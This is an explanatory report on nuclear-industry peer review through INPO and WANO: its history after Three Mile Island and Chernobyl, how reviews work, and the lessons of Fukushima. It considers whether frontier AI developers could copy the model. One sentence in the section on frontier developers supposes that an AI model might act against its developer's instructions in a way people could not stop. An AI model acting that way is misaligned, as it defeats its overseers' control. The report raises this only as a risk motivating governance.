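# Industry peer review in nuclear power (INPO and WANO) as a model for frontier AI developers

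## How Three Mile Island led to INPO, and why AI developers are compared with it

Under industry peer review, companies that operate nuclear plants examine one another's plants and report the results confidentially to the company concerned. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) organises these reviews in the United States, and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators founded after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, organises them worldwide. US electric utilities created INPO in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Some people who work on AI policy now suggest that the companies building the most capable AI systems should set up something similar.

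### The accident and the Kemeny commission

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's Unit 2 stopped, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room led the crew to believe the valve had closed, and cooling water drained out for more than two hours. Other instruments made them think the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply that would have kept the core covered. About half the core melted. The containment building held most of the radioactive material, and later studies found no measurable effect on the health of people nearby.

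In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident, a relief valve had also stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the crew there had also cut back the cooling water before they found the fault. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Nobody warned the crew at Three Mile Island. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of how the industry changed after the accident, reported that officials remembered each utility of that period as an "island unto itself" or an "independent barony".

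President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. In its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, published at the end of October 1979, the commission called for strict standards from the government regulator. It said that meeting government requirements does not guarantee safety, so the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". It asked for standards covering management and procedures, independent evaluations to check them, and a communications network so that each plant would learn quickly of trouble at the others. It thought the "recently created" INPO, or a similar organisation, might be suited to this work.

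### How the utilities created INPO

The commissioners could describe INPO as recently created because the industry had acted before they reported. On 28 June 1979, three months after the accident, four industry associations announced plans for a national institute that would set benchmarks for excellence in nuclear operations. Chauncey Starr, vice chairman of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' joint research organisation, agreed to help form it. The *our history* page on INPO's website presents the founding as a response to the commission's recommendations, which is only partly right.

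Mattson (1979), in *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives*, described Starr's progress by late summer. Roger Mattson led the task force on the lessons of the accident for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses US nuclear plants and can shut them down. He told the commissioners that the planners hoped to start work by January 1980 with about 200 staff, but still had to convince some 250 utility chief executives that the institute would be useful. The planners also expected to make participation a condition of joining a new mutual insurance scheme. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the insurer that US plant owners run jointly, has a similar requirement today. Nobody had ordered the utilities to found the institute, but their decision was not purely voluntary either, since a presidential commission was sitting and Mattson's task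 force was drawing up new licensing requirements at the time.

The industry's *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1979) proposed that teams of four to six people, mostly INPO staff, evaluate each plant about once a year. Other staff would accredit training programmes and study reports of operating problems, so that the lessons reached every plant. The institute would help the utilities help themselves without taking over their managers' responsibilities, and would cost about $11 million a year. William Lee of Duke Power chaired the steering committee. INPO itself borrowed partly from other industries, as Starr looked for advisers in other fields with strong safety programmes. One of them, Jerome Lederer, had been director of safety at NASA and head of the Flight Safety Foundation.

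The utilities formally established INPO in December 1979. Its first chief executive, from 1980, was Dennis Wilkinson, who had been the first commanding officer of the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear-powered submarine (American Nuclear Society, *Honoring Dennis Wilkinson on the 106th anniversary of his birth*). The institute took several years to reach full strength. In July 1980, Wilkinson (1980) wrote that he could field two evaluation teams but needed eight to reach every operating plant annually, and that his toughest immediate problem was finding experienced people. His successor, Pate, wrote in *Le rôle de l'INPO aux Etats-Unis* (1986) that INPO had begun with a small group on loan from other organisations and now had more than 400 specialists, who had carried out 231 plant evaluations. An industry that wanted a similar body quickly would face the same shortage of experts who are free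 to leave their posts.

### A board of chief executives

Utilities pay for INPO and govern it. Its members have always included every company authorized to operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States, and mergers and sales have reduced the number of these companies from 27 in 2007 to 22 now. Members pay dues based on how many plants and reactors they have. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), members elect the board each year, and the 2007 board consisted of twelve utility chief executives and two company presidents.

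In its part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO calls this arrangement an unusual step, since the industry oversees INPO while also giving it the authority to press the industry to change. Chief executives, rather than safety managers, sit on the board because reviewers often trace a plant's problems to its managers or its budget, and the head of the company can change both. A chief executive who has helped set the standards is also in a weak position to object when reviewers apply them to the executive's own company. Jeff Place, an INPO executive vice president, told Gallier (2026), in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, that the utility chief executives on the board "expect us to be demanding of their performance".

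The drawback is that the executives who oversee INPO also run the plants it examines. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for its services. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) mentions this criticism in a footnote to a largely admiring account of INPO. It was written by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, the presidential commission on the 2010 oil-rig disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, which studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. INPO has two partial answers to the criticism. An advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the nuclear industry, including educators, scientists and experts in finance, reviews its work. INPO also leaves publicity and lobbying for nuclear power to other organisations. But the council only advises, and the chief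 executives decide. The Kemeny commission had asked for independent evaluations, and the body the utilities set up is independent of the plant under review but not of the industry.

### INPO and the regulator

INPO did not take over any of the NRC's legal powers. NRC inspectors check whether a plant complies with federal rules in specific areas. INPO's reviewers compare it with standards of excellence that often go beyond those rules, and also look at matters such as leadership and the performance of the company's head office. Each operator remains responsible for the safety of its plants. When INPO staff find something that the law requires an operator to report, they tell the operator's managers. If the operator does not report it, INPO must ensure that the NRC learns of it.

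In practice, the NRC and INPO rely on each other. The NRC uses operating data that INPO collects and, subject to a yearly check, accepts INPO's accreditation of training programmes as meeting its own training rule. The two coordinate under a memorandum of agreement from December 2022, and the NRC scheduled their 2026 meeting for 26 August. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, as saying that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has also defended a plan to cut the number of NRC inspections by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. The plan matters because the usual case for INPO depends on the regulator continuing to inspect.

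The Deepwater Horizon commission held that self-policing supplements government oversight but cannot replace it, and cited the large investment banks as an example. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let them assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later its chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed", after firms such as Bear Stearns had failed to allow for a sharp fall in the housing market.

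### Frontier developers and the nuclear analogy

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. In late 2026 the leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their competitors include several Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The nuclear comparison comes from a fear of rare but very large harms. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack essential services, or it might act against its developer's instructions in a way that people could not stop. A company can go years without such an event and come to believe that its precautions are good enough. The Deepwater Horizon commission saw this complacency in both nuclear power and deepwater drilling, where complex technology carries a small chance of catastrophe and major accidents are far apart.

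Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common, but few of them concern power plants. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorted them by the problem they address:

- the early years of a transformative technology, when scientists and governments first tried to control the atomic bomb;
- security and strategy between rival states, including deterrence;
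- international institutions and agreements;
- domestic safety regulation.

Most of this work concerns weapons, rivalry and international control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear safeguards and safety, is often used as a model, and several writers propose controlling advanced computer chips much as governments control the material for bombs. Work on domestic safety is newer. It covers regulators such as the NRC and the US aviation authority, the law on liability for nuclear accidents, and systems for reporting incidents. Some writers propose private auditors under public supervision. Hatz describes no domestic safety work on operators reviewing one another.

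Critics of an "IAEA for AI" point out that software is much harder to track than uranium, that private companies rather than governments lead AI development, and that there is no consensus on the risks. The first two objections are weaker against a peer-review body like INPO. Tracking is less of a problem because members invite the reviewers in, and INPO's members are mostly companies too. The lack of consensus remains a problem. The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 left utilities in no doubt that a reactor core could melt, but frontier developers have had no comparable demonstration of the outcomes they fear most.

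Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it offers concepts, warnings and a wider sense of what is politically possible. That argument does not extend to the proposal for an INPO for AI, because copying an institution requires roughly the same conditions that made the original work.

### The argument for an INPO for AI

Put as a set of premises, the case runs as follows:

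1. A severe accident at one firm harms every firm in the industry, because the public and the government turn against all of them.
2. The firms employ most of the people who know the technology well enough to judge whether it is safe.
3. Staff speak more freely to visiting colleagues who will keep a confidence than to officials who can punish them, so peer reviewers find problems that regulators miss.
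4. Peers can make a firm act on what the reviewers find.
5. Frontier developers are in the same position as nuclear operators in these respects, and could therefore make themselves safer by reviewing one another.

The Deepwater Horizon commission gave shared harm and scarce expertise as general reasons why industries police themselves. Governments can seldom match private salaries for the few people with the right experience, whereas INPO bases its pay on the industry's. The claim about candour relies more on the word of INPO, which says that frank conversation with plant staff depends on an assurance that the information will stay private. This is plausible, but INPO keeps its reports secret and therefore has an interest in making the claim.

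Most of the dispute is about the last step. Nuclear operators run a small number of well-understood designs at fixed sites, and in 1979 they rarely competed with one another for customers. Frontier developers sell rival products, guard their methods, and replace their models within months. The argument also depends on two things missing from the list. One is that peer review made nuclear plants safer, an effect that is hard to separate from everything else that changed after 1979. The other is a regulator with the power to close a plant. INPO has always worked alongside the NRC, which has that power, but a body for AI developers might have to work without an equivalent. The following sections test each premise, first against the nuclear record and then against what AI companies do now.

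## What happens in a nuclear peer review

In a peer review, a team that includes practitioners from other operators examines one operator's plant and reports to that operator in confidence. WANO's *Peer Review* web page defines it more loosely, as a review by an independent team from outside the member's organisation, which would also cover a visit from a consulting firm. Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen (2003) set a stricter condition in *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*, written for a European research project on how nuclear organisations learn. They say that peer reviewers must have personal experience of the work they review. A maintenance manager who has tried a certain way of planning repairs knows where it tends to go wrong, and uses that knowledge as an unwritten standard.

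INPO uses the term "evaluations" for its reviews of US plants. It also runs WANO's regional centre in Atlanta, so its full evaluations now count as WANO peer reviews too, and the two bodies use much the same method.

### Before the team arrives

In *Changing Business as Usual*, the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill described INPO's review teams as they were in 2011. A team had about 20 members. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were utility employees on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months, and a third were peers who joined for that one visit and could not come from the utility under review. INPO now says a full team has 18 to 25 members.

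Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant who joined his first WANO review in 2013, described in Nuclear Engineering International what WANO requires of its reviewers. They need at least five years in the industry and must have reached a post such as shift manager or deputy department head. A team leader needs ten years and the rank of a plant manager, to deal with the host plant's managers as an equal.

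*派駐美國核能運轉協會(INPO)擔任連絡工程師* (黃, 2013) records the timetable of an INPO evaluation. 黃, an engineer at the Taiwan Power Company, spent 18 months at INPO from 2011 and qualified there as an evaluator.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Six months before the visit | INPO assembles the team and contacts the plant |
| Five months before | INPO asks the plant for information |
| Six weeks before | The team manager visits the plant |
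| One month before | Reviewers watch operating crews on the plant's simulator |
| Two weeks before | The team analyses the plant's data |
| One week before | The team meets in seclusion to plan the visit |
| Two weeks on site | Reviewers observe work, hold daily meetings and brief the plant manager on the second Friday |
| Two weeks after | The team writes its report and assesses each area |
| Five weeks after | INPO holds the formal exit meeting |
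| Seven weeks after | INPO issues an interim report |
| Six months after | INPO issues the final report |

The process therefore lasts about a year, although the team itself works on it for only five or six weeks.

The simulator is a replica of the control room where crews respond to staged faults and emergencies. The crew at Three Mile Island made their worst mistakes while trying to interpret confusing instruments under pressure. Reviewers are unlikely to see a real emergency during a two-week visit, so a staged one is their best chance to see how a crew behaves under that kind of pressure.

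Much of the plant's own work also comes before the visit. It sends the team organisation charts, procedures, performance data and a critical self-assessment, which the reviewers use to list the weaknesses they expect to find. WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), a guide for plants about to start up, recommends that managers form a preparation team about 18 months ahead. Some of the benefit of a review may therefore come before anyone visits. However, Wahlström and colleagues noted that some plants assess themselves first in order to stay ahead of the reviewers and reduce the number of findings.

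### Two weeks on site

The start-up guide contains one of the most detailed public accounts of the visit itself. WANO states there that reviewers follow the same principles as at operating plants. They spend the first week on individual functions, such as operations, maintenance, engineering, chemistry, radiation protection and training. They interview staff and read documents, but mostly they watch people work in the plant, observing, for example, whether workers follow procedures and how supervisors check the results. Reviewers usually cover an area in pairs, but the two often separate to see more.

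Each reviewer has a counterpart at the plant, normally the most senior manager of the area under review. The counterpart checks the reviewer's notes for errors every day and explains whether the reviewer saw normal practice or an exception. If the two cannot agree, the counterpart can take the dispute to the plant manager, who raises it with the team leader. The plant also appoints a "host peer", a senior employee who joins the review team as a full member. The host peer attends the team's meetings, challenges conclusions they think are wrong, and helps the plant with its corrections after the team leaves.

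The team meets daily to pool what its members have seen. Members have to be able to answer the question "so what" about any observation, as Wahlström and colleagues reported. Suppose a reviewer sees a technician finish a job without opening the written procedure. One lapse may mean little, but if colleagues have seen the same thing in two other departments, and supervisors stood by without objecting, the team has evidence of a habit that managers tolerate. Over the middle weekend the team chooses which issues to investigate further, and in the second week it looks for their causes, including whether the plant's leaders can find and fix problems themselves.

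Kovynev wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that reviewers should behave as "partners, not inspectors", but conceded that nobody who likes their job enjoys having their performance reviewed. Wahlström and colleagues also found that many people at host plants regard the review as one more burden.

### Performance objectives and areas for improvement

Reviewers compare what they see with written performance objectives, which describe the results that a well-run plant should achieve. WANO's *Performance Objectives Factsheet* (2023) lists 50 of them, seven of which concern the company's head office. The objective for operational risk, for instance, is that the risk from planned work and out-of-service equipment "is maintained low". Another is that staff share operating experience and use it to prevent events. The factsheet omits the more detailed criteria under each objective.

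A plant should aim to achieve every objective, but it can reach excellence in an area without meeting every criterion. This is one reason a review differs from a checklist. INPO strongly discourages box-ticking, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, and does not write its reports as checklists.

The drawback is that much depends on the reviewers' judgement. Wahlström and colleagues thought that the lack of firm norms was perhaps the largest methodological problem in peer review. Reviewers bring their own ideas of good performance, which lets them notice things no rulebook anticipates, but they may also mistake the habits of their own country or company for good practice. The three researchers relied on WANO's documents and conversations with its staff, so they could not say how often this happens. As a safeguard, staff at WANO's regional centres who were not on the team check the findings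 for consistency.

When the team finds a significant gap, it writes an "area for improvement", a formal description of a shortfall from excellence that harms, or could harm, safety or reliability. The team sets out the supporting facts, how widespread the problem is, its possible consequences and its probable cause. It may also explain why the plant's managers failed to recognise or correct the problem. Reviewers also record strengths that other plants could copy.

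The utility's chief executive receives the team's conclusions at the exit meeting. INPO's representatives often add comments there to help the company deal with a potential problem before it affects performance. INPO describes these comments as subjective and intuitive in its chapter of the 2026 NRC report. A government inspector who must justify each finding against a rule would have much less room to make such comments.

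### Ratings and return visits

INPO also gives each plant an overall rating from 1 to 5. 黃 explained the grades as they stood in 2013:

- **1:** performance is excellent, most areas meet the industry's standards of excellence, and there are no significant weaknesses.
- **2:** performance is exemplary, many areas meet those standards, and there are no significant weaknesses.
- **3:** performance is broadly in line with the industry's high standards, but many areas need improvement and some weaknesses may be significant.
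- **4:** performance is acceptable, but there are significant weaknesses in many areas.
- **5:** performance is unacceptable, the margin of nuclear safety has shrunk, and managers must act at once.

In 2011 about 40 percent of plants had an INPO rating of 1, another 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or a 4. No plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. The Deepwater Horizon commission wrote that a 5 would trigger a shutdown, but INPO has no legal power to order one, so the operator or the NRC would have to do it. The ratings get much of their influence from being shared with other chief executives and the industry's insurer.

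The plant responds to the report in writing, listing the actions it plans for each area for improvement. At later evaluations, INPO's reviewers check whether the plant has dealt with each area, whether any new findings relate to those of the previous two evaluations, and whether unfinished work has made satisfactory progress. WANO sends a smaller team, often with some of the original reviewers, about two years after the main review.

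Reviewers who return to a plant sometimes find that a problem remains. Wahlström and colleagues reported that the same observations tend to recur, as they do in the industry's quality audits. They suggested that the findings may be too abstract to connect with daily work, that they may reflect organisational dilemmas with no good solution, or that the plant may have too many urgent tasks. If the cause is a dilemma with no good solution, an accurate review and a willing operator may not be enough to fix the problem.

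### What INPO has changed since 2011

In 2011 INPO sent a full team to every plant every 24 months. Full teams now come about every four years, as WANO peer reviews. INPO introduced the "continuum site visit" in 2021 and makes one halfway between full reviews. The basic team has only four members: the INPO official who monitors the plant, a specialist in how organisations work, a representative for the exit meeting, and a host peer. INPO adds reviewers depending on the plant's performance. The team still rates the plant from 1 to 5, but writes "areas of concern" instead of areas for improvement. INPO's reasons for the change were that the industry's performance had improved and that treating every plant alike put an unnecessary load on the good ones.

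INPO relies more on data to cover the longer gaps. Since the second half of 2014 it has monitored plants continuously, and each monitoring leader follows about six of them. The leaders look for subtle signs of decline, discuss them with the plant's managers and send each US plant a summary of its performance twice a quarter. INPO places plants in one of three main categories:

- **Monitoring** is for exemplary plants that find and correct their own weaknesses, and INPO has only routine contact with them.
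- **Augmented monitoring** is for strong plants with some gaps, which need a detailed improvement plan.
- **Full monitoring** is for plants that pose a higher risk to the industry and generally cannot recover without outside help. Within this group, INPO can single out a plant for "special focus".

In January 2026, INPO executive vice president Jeff Place told Gallier that just under 70 percent of stations were in the lightest category and that INPO wants 90 percent there by 2030. The approach directs reviewers to the plants that need them most. However, INPO assigns the categories itself, so the target gives it some reason to be generous. Reviewers on site also notice some things that data capture poorly, such as a supervisor who ignores someone taking a shortcut.

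The system still takes a lot of people. INPO has about 305 permanent employees, or around 375 including those on loan, and it expected to borrow about 650 more from the industry for short assignments in 2025. Its budget is about $110 million a year, ten times what its planners proposed in 1979, without adjusting for inflation. Jim Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, said that some 13,000 experts had taken part in its reviews, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Reviewers who return to their own plants bring back what they have seen, so their employers also benefit from lending them.

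INPO also reviews head offices every six years, with a follow-up about halfway between reviews. In 黃's time, a head-office review team had about 11 members, including two industry executives, and gave no rating.

### Training accreditation and shared experience

INPO also evaluates the programmes in which utilities train their operators, maintenance workers and other staff, but a separate body, the National Nuclear Accrediting Board, decides whether to accredit them. The board has 16 to 24 members, who come from the nuclear industry, universities and industrial training outside the nuclear field, and include people nominated by the NRC. Five members sit on each case, and three of the five must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The utilities are therefore in a minority when the board votes, unlike on INPO's own board of directors. The five members can grant, renew, defer or withdraw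 accreditation, or put a programme on probation. Each programme must renew its accreditation every six years.

The other continuous activity is sharing operating experience, meaning reports of what has gone wrong at each plant. Members enter events in a database that INPO runs. They must file a first record of the most urgent events within six INPO business days, and of a middle group within about a month. They have 90 days to file a complete record of the rest. INPO's staff analyse the events and can issue a report to all members at one of four levels. Level 1 and 2 reports contain recommendations that every member must act on, and reviewers later check at each plant whether the actions have worked. Level 3 and 4 reports are for information only.

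In the autumn of 2016, INPO saw a rise in events that pointed to weaknesses in operators' basic skills. It issued a Level 1 report, *Line of Sight to the Reactor Core*, and its teams made more than 20 visits in 2017 and 2018 to watch operators in training and at work. INPO says these skills have improved lastingly, but it is judging its own programme. A system like this might have warned the crew at Three Mile Island about the earlier stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

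### How peer review differs from inspection, audit and certification

Outsiders often use these terms interchangeably. The table distinguishes them by who examines the plant, what they compare it with, who reads the findings and what can happen as a result.

| | Who examines | Against what standard | Who reads the result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Practitioners from other operators, with staff of INPO or WANO | The industry's own standards of excellence | The operator's managers, and INPO or WANO | The operator corrects the gaps and reviewers return |
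| Regulatory inspection | Government officials | Laws, regulations and the plant's licence | The regulator, the operator and often the public | Orders, penalties or a shutdown |
| Audit | The company's own oversight staff or an outside firm | A fixed set of written requirements | Whoever commissioned the audit | The commissioner decides |
| Certification | A body with authority to issue certificates | A standard with a pass mark | Anyone who relies on the certificate | The body grants, refuses or withdraws the certificate |
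| Third-party assessment | An outside organisation that does not build or run the thing it examines | Whatever the assessor, the client or the law sets | The client, and sometimes the public | Whatever the contract or the law provides |

In practice the categories overlap. Training accreditation is a form of certification, but the board relies partly on evaluations that INPO organises. The IAEA sends review teams much like WANO's, but at the request of a government. Its results have often become public, which Wahlström and colleagues thought made its reports more diplomatic. They found regulators' reviews more formal, because a regulator can act against the plant.

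Whether a permanent INPO evaluator counts as a peer can depend on how long they have been in the job. Place was plainly a peer when he joined INPO as a senior evaluator, after working at four nuclear stations for three utilities. He later moved into INPO's management, but an evaluator who stays in the job for decades is harder to classify. Wahlström and colleagues assumed that reviewers are close to the work in their daily jobs, which eventually stops being true of a career reviewer. They still wanted each team to include enough of WANO's own staff to maintain the programme's traditions, although those staff usually served for five years or less.

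The definition applies to the whole team, which must include practitioners from other operators but may also include other people. INPO's full teams clearly meet it. Its earliest teams are more doubtful cases, because INPO began adding industry peers only in 1985, five years after it first used its performance objectives. Until then, the only current practitioners on its teams were staff on loan from utilities. Today's four-person visits are also doubtful, because the one peer on the basic team is a host peer, who normally works at the plant under review. Unless INPO adds reviewers from other utilities or one of its own three reviewers is on loan from one, the visit is closer to a third-party assessment by an industry body.

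By the definition here, a review by a consultant whom the plant hires is a third-party assessment, not a peer review, because the plant chooses the consultant, sets the questions and can ignore the report, and no other operator takes part. This holds even though the consultant may be a retired plant manager who has more experience than anyone on an INPO team and speaks just as frankly. Wahlström and colleagues thought that reviews which a utility commissions for itself can be even more open than WANO's, but are vulnerable to hidden agendas because they have no established form. Such reviews can still have large effects. In the 1990s the Canadian utility Ontario Hydro had all its nuclear plants reviewed, then shut several of them down for extended periods. Its management wanted to know the answer and was ready to act on it, whereas a peer-review body also has to deal with operators that don't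 want to know or aren't ready to act.

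## The World Association of Nuclear Operators, from Chernobyl to after Fukushima

INPO's members all work under one regulator and answer to one national public. The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe and weakened support for nuclear power even in countries that had never built a reactor of Chernobyl's type. Western and Soviet operators had no regular way to examine each other's plants. Operators from both sides founded WANO in 1989, and it eventually made such examinations routine.

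### Moscow, 1989

WANO held its founding meeting in Moscow on 15 May 1989. The hosts were Lord Marshall of Goring, chairman of the Central Electricity Generating Board, Britain's largest utility, and Nikolai Lukonin, the Soviet minister of atomic energy. The organisers said that nearly all of the world's 150 or so nuclear operators, from 31 countries, had come to sign the charter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*. The new association aimed to prevent accidents and improve the industry's public image. Marshall told the delegates it was sad that "we have needed accidents to persuade us". He was WANO's first chairman, serving until 1993.

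Governments stayed outside WANO. In June 1989, the British energy minister, Michael Spicer, told Parliament that his department had sent nobody to Moscow. He said that WANO was independent of government, though he supported its aims (Hansard, 1989).

One reason to leave governments out is that they do not run the plants. Meserve (2009), in *The global nuclear safety regime*, argued that the operator controls what happens in a plant and can therefore best keep it safe, while a national regulator polices the operator. Meserve, a former chairman of the NRC, also doubted that any country would soon give an international regulator authority over plants that supply its electricity. By contrast, members of an association of operators let foreign colleagues into their plants and listen to their advice, and no state gives up legal power. Governments also already had their own nuclear body, the IAEA.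 On 6 June 1989 Marshall signed an agreement with its director general, Hans Blix, under which WANO and the IAEA would exchange technical reports and reviews of operating experience, as Hansard records.

The line between operators and governments has always been clearer in some countries than in others. The Soviet state ran the country's reactors, which is why a minister was one of the hosts. Several of the largest members today, including those in Russia, China and France, are state-owned companies.

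### Four regions and a London office

World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* notes that WANO took many of its programmes from INPO, but its organisation is looser. It is a company limited by guarantee, registered in England, so it has members instead of shareholders. Four regional centres, in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, do most of the work, and an office in London coordinates them. A centre's director answers to both a regional governing board and WANO's chief executive, as Ingemar Engkvist, a Swedish utility executive, did when he ran the Paris centre, according to atw's *No Other Industry in the World Sees Competitors Collaborate and Share Best Practices* (2022).

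A worldwide governing board oversees the centres. A 2012 chart by Laurent Stricker, then WANO's chairman, lists the chairman, the president, the regional chairmen, and chief executives whom the regions nominate. It also has a heading for the most influential utility in each region, so the larger companies can expect to be represented. The heads of the Russian and Ukrainian operators both sat on the board then, ten years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The arrangement suits members who differ in language, reactor type and politics, but makes it harder to hold them all to the same standard.

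Membership is voluntary, but every commercial nuclear plant in the world belongs, according to *WANO's Contribution to Safe Nuclear Power Development* (Mitchell, 2019). Members are companies that operate or own plants, along with others that have a significant effect on nuclear safety. Dalrymple, who interviewed WANO's leaders for a trade magazine in 2013, found that fuel suppliers and the firms that design and build reactors were not members, except for the French company Areva, which qualified because it ran a reprocessing plant. WANO now has more than 125 members with more than 460 reactors.

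WANO's staff is small for that task. It employed 170 people in 2011 and has about 420 now, some of them on loan from members for two years at a time. INPO has almost as many people and works mostly on plants in one country.

### Peer review becomes an obligation

In 1989 WANO had no power to send a team to a plant, so peer review began with plants that volunteered. The first team went to the Paks plant in Hungary in 1992, and WANO made the reviews an official programme a year later. By 2003 it had carried out 200. In 2006 its members made hosting a review a membership obligation, and by 2010 every commercial plant had received at least one. Dalrymple put the total at 500 by mid-2013.

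WANO therefore took eighteen years to review every plant once. Before 2011 a member had to host a review only every six years, while INPO sent a full team to each US plant every two years. Members also shared information unevenly, reporting several hundred events a year in total but never any from some reactors. Jacques Régaldo, who succeeded Stricker as chairman, told Dalrymple in 2013 that no such "silent units" remained.

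### What reviewers had seen at TEPCO

The hardest test of this system came at Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor plant on Japan's east coast owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. The three running reactors shut down, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed. The first of seven tsunamis arrived 41 minutes after the earthquake, and the highest wave reached 14 to 15 metres. TEPCO had designed the plant for a tsunami of about 6 metres, and Units 1 to 4 stood only 10 metres above the sea. Water flooded the generators and switchgear, and the cores of three reactors melted. More than 140,000 people had to leave their homes.

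Outside bodies had reviewed each of TEPCO's sites before the accident. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) lists these reviews, not counting follow-up visits. Some were by the IAEA and some by the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute (JANTI), the Japanese industry's own body.

| Site | WANO | IAEA | JANTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi | 2 | 0 | 2 |
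| Fukushima Daini | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Head office | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Reviewers had visited Fukushima Daiichi four times before the accident. Their findings across TEPCO mainly concerned operations, maintenance and radiation control, and the company says it acted on all of them.

The Fukushima accident began with a tsunami much higher than TEPCO, the plant's operator, had planned for, and peer review at that time was poorly suited to finding such an error. Reviewers compared a plant's working practices with those at good plants. Estimating how high a tsunami could be requires seismologists, and plant managers and shift supervisors cannot do it by watching maintenance for two weeks. It was also not considered their job, because the operator proposes the hazards that a plant must withstand and the regulator judges the proposal. In Japan, both the operator and the regulator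 misjudged the tsunami hazard. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a US research institute, found that TEPCO's own preliminary simulations in 2008 had suggested a far greater tsunami risk. TEPCO did not follow them up, and told the regulator about them only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

WANO's reviews also largely left out severe accidents, in which the core melts, because WANO concentrated on preventing accidents and gave little attention to limiting those that had already begun. The workers at Fukushima Daiichi had no procedures for opening the containment vents after a total loss of power, and TEPCO had never trained them for accidents at several reactors at once.

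WANO had nonetheless warned TEPCO about flooding. In December 1999 a storm drove water over the defences of the Blayais plant in France and disabled safety systems at two of its four reactors. The French operator and regulator began a ten-year programme that raised seawalls and made underground rooms watertight, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Bodies*, a 2014 report by the audit office of the US Congress. WANO issued two reports on the flood, one with recommendations for every operator. At TEPCO's request, INPO later examined how the company had handled the reports. INPO's *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* (2012) explains that staff at the plant judged them irrelevant because it stood on an ocean and its design already allowed for high winds. Managers told INPO that they took no action on a report if the direct cause of the event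 was absent from their own plants. They did not ask whether something else could flood the same rooms. INPO thought a broader reading might have led TEPCO to consider watertight doors.

TEPCO acknowledged that some review or audit was always under way, and that many employees felt dealing with the findings got in the way of their normal work. They seemed to be trying to avoid findings altogether. When outside reviewers criticised radiation control, only the radiation staff learned from it, and nobody asked whether other departments had the same weakness. TEPCO's internal auditors, appointed after the company admitted in 2002 that it had falsified inspection records, did not examine the plant's design or its preparations for a severe accident.

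Vladimir Asmolov, WANO's president at the time, gave a different account. The blog nf2045 (2012) quotes a report in which he said that WANO and IAEA missions had identified weaknesses in the Japanese system over several years, and that Japan had not acted on them. His examples were that the regulator sat inside the industry ministry, that it lacked technical competence, and that TEPCO had failed to modernise its plants after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The first two concern the regulator, which WANO does not review. If a WANO team did press TEPCO to modernise, the evidence is in confidential reports, and there is no sign of it in TEPCO's own summary of the findings.

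INPO found that TEPCO's preparations for a severe accident were similar in many respects to those at many other plants around the world. This is awkward for peer review, because peers are good at noticing that a plant has fallen behind the rest but much less likely to notice a weakness that their own plants share. Reviewers from AI companies that train and test their models in similar ways would have the same difficulty.

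### The reforms agreed in Shenzhen

WANO set up a commission within weeks of the Fukushima accident. Tom Mitchell, then chief executive of Ontario Power Generation, led the commission, which had 14 senior executives from 12 countries. A list by George Felgate, WANO's managing director, includes Russian, Ukrainian, Chinese and Japanese members. In October 2011, WANO's members met in Shenzhen and unanimously approved the commission's five recommendations, which WANO turned into twelve projects due by 2015.

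World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO* reported WANO's position that the accident "was not a failure of WANO" but had exposed gaps in its work. That is fair in a narrow sense, since nobody had asked its reviewers to check tsunami defences. But WANO's members, which include TEPCO, had decided what the reviews would cover.

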